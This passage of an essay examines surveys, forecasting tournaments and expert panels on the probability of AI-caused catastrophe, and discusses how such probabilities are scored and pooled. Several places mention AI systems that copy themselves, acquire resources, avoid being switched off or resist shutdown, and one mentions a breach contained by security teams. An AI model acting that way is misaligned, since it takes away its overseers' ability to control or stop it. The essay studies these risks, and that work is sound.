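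AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon". They had still not appeared in March 2026, when the creator of a Manifold prediction market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), decided to extend its deadline to wait for them.

The commentator Richard Hanania quotes higher figures from a survey dated December 2024. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, with a quarter of respondents giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 25% or more. Hanania doesn't name the survey or give the number of respondents or the exact question, and he doesn't connect it with the AI Impacts survey of that year. The higher median is therefore poor evidence that researchers had become more worried. The version of the AI Impacts question about losing control of AI already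 had a median of 10% in 2023, with a wider spread.

### Surveys of safety specialists

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the lowest and highest were 5% and 95%.

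The question didn't mention AI, so the answers should cover every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad.

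An earlier survey of 44 people, many at organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked two questions about existential risk from AI, and the median answers were 20% and 30%. One reader of *existential risk from ai survey results* pointed out that these answers were notably higher than those in three previous anonymous surveys.

Specialists may give higher estimates because they know more about the danger. But people who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to go into AI safety, while those who study the arguments and find them weak probably work on something else. We would therefore expect a high median among safety specialists even if the arguments were poor. The Summit's organisers narrowed the group further by choosing whom to invite, and one critic guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field.

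A self-selected group can give high estimates without having any expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard University event a slightly altered form of the broad AI Impacts question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

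### Whether AI researchers are experts on this question

Many AI researchers know little about the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. He asked how much they agreed with various statements rather than asking for probabilities. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

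Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and others as an agent that might resist. The first view was more common among people who knew less about safety research. For instance, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject.

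He suggests that ignorance of the safety literature may explain much of the scepticism, but his results support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and about ten respondents were safety researchers, who would be familiar with the terms and worried.

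Field also tested his explanation more directly with an experiment. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of them clearly changed people's opinions. A short passage can't replace years of study, and with about 22 people per text, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. But the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

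Machine learning researchers are well placed to judge whether training can produce systems with unintended goals. But whether governments and companies would contain such a system depends on politics, security and military power, which expertise in building AI doesn't cover.

AI researchers' forecasts of AI progress can change quickly. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. Grace and colleagues report that this date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. A 13-year shift in little more than a year is a reason not to treat researchers' estimates of catastrophe as precise.

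Grace makes the more modest claim that the surveys disprove a common assertion that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. More than half of the 2023 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 55% of those asked also thought that people's concerns about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Evidently, many researchers take the danger seriously without sharing the public's view of it.

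### What researchers want done about the risk

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% of respondents also said that society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. A plan to expand safety research would therefore have wider support among researchers than a plan to slow AI down, but AI Impacts didn't ask how much more research they wanted or what they would give up for it.

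People who think the risk is high don't always ask for more technical research. The Summit's attendees could each choose up to three of fourteen areas as most in need of significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth, behind areas such as advocacy, policy and relations between the United States and China. They were judging where extra money would help most, given what the field already spends, so they may still have thought technical research important. Several were more worried about people using obedient AI systems to seize power, which research on controlling AI would do little to prevent.

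## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

AI Impacts paid its respondents $50 regardless of their answers, and it had no way to check their estimates of the probability of extinction. Forecasting tournaments are designed to get more careful answers. The organisers ask people to write down their reasons, let them argue with forecasters who disagree, and reward them for accuracy.

These rewards only help if honesty is the best strategy, so organisers choose scoring formulas that make it so. One common formula counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The result is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance. If she says so, she can expect this penalty:

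0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

If she says 5% to sound level-headed, her expected penalty rises to 0.18. If she says 50% to get attention, it rises to 0.25.

A tournament cannot score forecasts of human extinction by 2100 against the outcome and pay for accuracy. Forecasters would have to wait most of a century for payment, and if extinction occurred, no one would be alive to receive it.

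### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. According to its report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their own forecasts, then refined them in teams, and each team summarized its members' main arguments. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations of forecasts because it wanted participants to improve each other's forecasts as well as their own.

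For questions about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The institute rewarded the forecasters whose predictions were closest to the groups' actual answers. The hope is that if the others are thinking hard about a question, the best way to predict their answer is to think hard about it too.

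A weakness of this method is that it gives forecasters a direct reason to study other forecasters, but only an indirect reason to get the risk right. For example, a forecaster who privately puts the risk at 10% might predict that superforecasters will say 0.5%, because she knows they tend to be sceptical. If they say 0.4%, she gets an excellent score, and her own 10% estimate has no effect on it.

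The people with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. Among AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they predicted one another well, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their high scores are weak evidence that their estimates of the risk are more accurate.

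The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and it counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. These were the median estimates for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
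| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for 2050 and eight for 2100, so part of the disagreement is about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

Team members spent much of their debate on how AI could kill everyone. Some forecasters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others thought that AI systems might wipe people out without meaning to, for example by fighting each other for resources or by cooling the planet to suit themselves.

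After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, but the question didn't mention a cause. Their earlier estimate of 0.225% was for extinction caused by AI, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1% in the main tournament. The increase from 0.225% to 1% may therefore be due as much to the wording as to AGI.

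Superforecasters still considered AI a priority despite their low estimates of its risk. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. When they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these threats, superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at current levels of spending.

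### Eight weeks of argument

The two groups barely moved towards each other during the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, and that they couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this explanation by bringing together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried participants, whom it found through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Participants read, debated online, and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarise the other's view.

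The sceptics' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected.

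The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI systems permanently controlled everyone would not count. One worried participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than extinction or collapse. The groups also disagreed widely about less extreme outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median worried participant gave 32%.

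Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary omitted the worried group's first argument, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

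### Which events would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events before 2030 would bring the groups closer together. A question is useful for this only if its answer is uncertain and would change somebody's estimate. The best question they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

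Take two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5%. If it didn't, she would go down to 19.4%. Blake would hardly move in either case. The gap would therefore be 30.3 points or 19.2 points. Their combined forecast gave the finding about a 22% chance, so the gap they should expect is:

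0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

The best question in the study would remove about 5% of their disagreement. Most of that reduction would come from people like Yael becoming less worried if METR finds nothing. The Hugging Face breach met only part of this test, because security teams stopped the models.

The answers to some questions would push the groups further apart. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved their own estimates, the worried participants would become much less worried, but the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Sceptics would learn most from other superforecasters becoming more worried. Each group trusted people like themselves, which makes it hard for any expert to settle the argument.

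The median participant in either group would not change their estimate of catastrophe in response to several much-discussed developments, including faster economic growth in the United States, apps written entirely by AI, and laws requiring tests before release, although some individuals would. Progress in mathematics would also matter very little. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the worried group's would be 20% instead of 24%. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant gave it 10%, but AI has since solved hundreds of open problems.

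The sceptics and the worried group agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would need humans for a long time, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

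Many sceptics still found their own estimates alarming. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. For people who think this way, much of the dispute over probabilities does not affect what governments should do.

### The expert panel's forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every few months. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel used the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

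Experts also gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The medians that assume neither scenario come from a Bloomberg article that the Greek news site Insider.gr carried.

| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
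|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

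The superforecasters' median for 2100 has barely changed since the 2022 tournament, in which different people took part. It rose from 2.13% to 2.4%, despite four years of rapid progress in AI. Their median for 2030 is ten times as high as it was in 2022, even though it now covers a much shorter period. The experts' median for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%. This drop may be due to sampling rather than a change in experts' views, because the 2022 figure came from only 30 people and the institute may have recruited a different kind of expert since then. The two groups' estimates for 2100 now differ by a factor of two, down from nearly six.

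Expert estimates of the total risk of catastrophe also depend on the pace of AI progress. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%.

Smaller disasters seem much more likely. The panel estimated the chance that AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters were less worried than experts about mass death but slightly more worried about disasters on this scale, which are closer to events they have seen. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors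 that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

Experts also expect cybercrime to be worse if AI advances quickly. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Rapid progress might also help governments suppress their citizens. If progress is rapid, experts give about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

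Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a forecast that assumes some event doesn't measure what the event would cause. The forecasts therefore don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk of catastrophe by a factor of five. A world in which AI advances rapidly by 2030 may also have fierce competition between countries and weak regulation, which would be dangerous in themselves. If governments slowed AI development but remained as hostile to each other, the risk might fall by less than a factor of five.

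Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models, but it shows that a government can act quickly.

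### Who has been right about AI progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' accuracy on 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
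|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four surprises were in the same direction, though even good forecasters will give less than 100% to some events that happen. Superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030.

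The superforecasters' caution made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, but the superforecasters' error was about half the experts'. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

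More recent forecasts of AI have a similar record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months usually took between six and 18 months.

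Some forecasting errors have been large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that by July. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024, the median forecast was that AI would not solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although fully validating the result could take several years.

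Todd, who joined the institute's panel in 2025, made the same mistake when he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. His review relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue, where AI has done especially well, so it isn't a neutral sample. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now.

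### Whether underestimating progress means underestimating risk

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study that found superforecasters judged events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That record is impressive, but it is little evidence of how well they can forecast events as far off as 2100, and their skill hasn't helped them predict AI progress.

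The sceptics' own reasoning supports raising their estimates. In the 2023 study, they put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% over the next thousand years but only 7.6% before 2100. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be very different for the 22nd century or later. If AI is arriving decades earlier than the sceptics expected, some of the danger they assigned to later centuries belongs in this one. They also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption has proved wrong for AI capabilities, so they should rely on it less when estimating the risk.

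But faster progress is only one part of the argument for catastrophe. The sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100. They gave low estimates mainly because they doubted that AI systems would develop goals that led to human extinction, thought that killing everyone would be hard, and expected society to respond. A high score in mathematics doesn't bear directly on these reasons. AI has also become far more capable than the sceptics predicted without causing mass deaths, which is mild evidence that capability alone is less dangerous than pessimists feared.

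Some people who correctly expected fast AI progress have also made mistaken predictions about harm. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warned that AI capable of causing billions of dollars of damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, judged this prediction likely false.

In the most direct test so far, tournament participants who were more accurate on the 38 short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about AI than the others. Only a few of those questions were about AI, so the test could have missed a connection between foreseeing AI progress and judging its dangers. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that company leaders' good record on predicting progress makes their risk estimates more reliable, whether those estimates are high, like Amodei's 25%, or low.

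In the 2026 panel, both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates of catastrophe when they assumed rapid progress, according to Insider.gr. This suggests that a superforecaster who is now convinced that progress will be rapid should raise their estimate for 2100 from 2.4% to about 5%. To justify an estimate as high as 25%, they would also have to change their minds about what goals powerful AI systems will have, or about whether people could stop them.

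## Whether these probabilities are reliable enough to use

Forecasters' records on short-range questions don't show whose estimate of the risk from AI to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that no estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is good enough to guide governments. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise and think companies may find them helpful. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, which a number alone doesn't provide. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence.

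### Frequencies, models and records

A forecaster can support a probability with past frequencies, a reliable model or a good track record. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe to count. People have proposed the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animal species as precedents, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Scientists can sometimes use a model to estimate the probability of an event that they have never observed. They have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and can work out from these how often a much larger one should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

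*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how easily a model without data gives different answers. In the model, humanity survives if AI stops improving, if people ban the dangerous research, if powerful AI has safe goals, or if people can detect and disable systems that lack them. Someone who knows nothing might give each safeguard a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail, which leaves a 6.25% chance of destruction. But some detection methods rely on well-behaved AI, so they fail if nobody can give AI safe goals. If half of the methods are of this kind, the chance of destruction rises to 9.4%. If the original model instead includes four more, unknown ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, the chance of destruction falls to 0.39%. The highest answer is 24 times the lowest, although the person has no new data. Real forecasters know more than this person, but the example is a reason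 to be cautious about any estimate built mostly from 50% guesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record of predicting elections shows skill at predicting an event unlike any other. They also say that ordinary scoring rules barely penalise exaggerated estimates of rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher, one would need about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion with a squared-error rule.

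Those figures depend heavily on the design of the test. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, somewhat more than a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart with the logarithmic scoring rule. Organisers could therefore identify a person who says 1% for everything unlikely. Identifying someone who never gives a probability below one in a million would take more than ten million questions. Neither test would show whether a person who forecasts these events well can also do so for AI.

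Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. They say there are also reasons for underestimation, but don't discuss them because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. Since most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, those reasons deserve as much attention.

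### Falsifiability

In a CNN story carried by Scripps News, Khlaaf demanded that scientific claims be falsifiable. Every estimate between 0% and 100% has trouble meeting that standard. Humanity's survival until 2036 would not disprove Hubinger's estimate, because he never called extinction likely, and if humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to check it.

Nobody can refute a 10% chance of rain from one day's weather, but people can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days for which a forecaster says 10%. Extinction can't be repeated, so the best substitute is to test the beliefs behind the estimate. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, suggests that people state in advance how events would change their minds. He imagines two people who put the risk at one in a million and at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance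 of an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off American electricity for a day, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second sees an 80% chance of the attack and would go up to only 10.2%.

Putting the example in numbers reveals a mistake that would have been hidden in words. If there is a 1% chance of an attack, and the risk after an attack would be one in a thousand, then the risk today must be at least one in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.001), which is ten times the first person's estimate. A check like this can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent, though consistent beliefs may still be wrong.

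Hickman also defends forecasts of events with few precedents. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. But these forecasters could learn from many earlier wars and could see troops gathering at the border. Answering even the best test question that Rosenberg and colleagues found would probably remove little of the disagreement about AI, so such evidence may arrive too slowly to settle policy.

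### Doing nothing also assumes a probability

A government that refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure certain to prevent $100 billion of damage is acting as if the chance of that damage were below 1%. Its decision makes sense only on that assumption, even if it has refused to estimate the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible. Englander agreed with that, but asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high.

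Their better defence is the political view that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant. It would also count against forcing companies to reserve compute for safety, but hardly against companies doing so voluntarily.

### Combining 0.1% and 20%

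Anyone who decides to use the estimates still has to combine them. After eight weeks of argument in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the sceptics' median was about 0.1% and the worried group's was 20%. The simplest way to combine these is to average them:

(0.1% + 20%) / 2 = 10.05%

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The square root of 999 × 4 is 63.2, so the combined odds are 1 to 63.2:

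1 / (1 + 63.2) = 1.6%

The geometric method, also called logarithmic pooling, is more sensitive than averaging to very low estimates. If the sceptics said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric method would give 0.16%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says the geometric method takes experts seriously when they give low probabilities. It has usually done better than averaging on real forecasts.

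Averaging is defensible when one group is right and nobody knows which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 50% chance that it is 20%, so the overall risk is 10.05%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging using a similar choice between two experts who say 1% and 10%. The geometric method fits better when everyone is careful and each person holds part of the evidence. A very low estimate may then mean that somebody knows something important. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains that this method amounts to averaging the experts' evidence.

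The two ways of averaging handle new evidence differently. Suppose researchers discover something that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptics' estimate should rise to 0.4% and the worried group's to 50%, which average 25%. But if policymakers average first and then update the 10.05%, they get 31%. The geometric method gives 6% in either order. If one group is right, the correct answer is 31%, because the worried group gave the discovery a higher probability and so now deserves more weight.

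The geometric method has its own inconsistency. Suppose Ann gives a 20% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment without extinction, while Ben gives 1% and 20%. They agree that the total risk is 21%. Combining their answers geometrically gives 4.8% for each outcome, a total of only 9.6%. Averaging them gives 10.5% for each outcome, a total of 21%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can avoid both kinds of inconsistency.

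How to combine the estimates should depend on where they came from and what they are for. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List conclude that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure, but that only other methods can be justified as ways of finding the truth. That seems too harsh here, because the two groups hold incompatible views of how the world changes, and a decision-maker who can't tell which view is right has good reason to average.

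Combining the experts' estimates still requires someone to choose the weights. If nine experts in ten sided with the sceptics and each expert counted equally, the average would be 2.1% instead of 10%. And no formula for combining estimates can correct an error that all the experts share. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining such figures only turns many baseless numbers into one.

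### Belief and plausibility

Another response is to replace the single probability with measures that separate randomness from ignorance, as Lohn (2026) recommends in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. "Belief", in Lohn's technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Here it is 1/6, because you know of one star among six sides. "Plausibility" is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome from 1. Here it is 4/6, because you know that two of the six sides are blank. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen, and it would close if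 you saw them.

Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts these to a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. A 25% chance of catastrophe could therefore stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], from an expert who claims to know everything relevant, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from one who has almost no evidence either way. The sceptics and the worried group could agree on how much evidence there is for catastrophe and differ only on how much there is against it.

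Lohn gives an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent pure ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so its plausibility is 100%. The chance that both experts are ignorant is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the combined belief in catastrophe is 32%.

If the remainders (0.85 and 0.80) are evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 for conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is 3% and its plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 4.2% (0.03 / 0.71).

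An analyst might instead treat each expert as only 30% reliable and assign the other 70% to ignorance. The experts' judgements then become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Yager's and Dempster's rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Logarithmic pooling suits experts who have read the same research and interpreted it differently, which is closer to the situation in AI.

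| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yager or Dempster | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliability) | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliability) | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliability) | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

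The same two experts can thus produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that people may judge the strength of evidence no better than they judge probabilities.

The 4.2% also depends on a hidden assumption, because the calculation starts from a 50% chance of catastrophe. An expert's estimate of 15% therefore counts as evidence against catastrophe, and the combined figure is lower than either expert's. If both experts had started from a 10% chance and raised it after seeing independent evidence, Bayes' rule would combine their answers into 28%. Lohn's method shows how much is unknown, but someone still has to choose the starting probability.

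A decision-maker can nevertheless use the last row of the table. A precaution that is certain to prevent the catastrophe is worth buying if it costs 3% of the damage, even if the risk is only 5%. It isn't worth buying if it costs 90% of the damage, even if the risk is 75%. If it costs 20%, the answer depends on where the risk lies between 5% and 75%, which nobody knows, so the sensible first step is to pay for research or take a cheaper temporary measure. This reasoning treats belief and plausibility as limits on the probability, which Lohn warns is not always valid when experts disagree. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it.

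### Communicating concern

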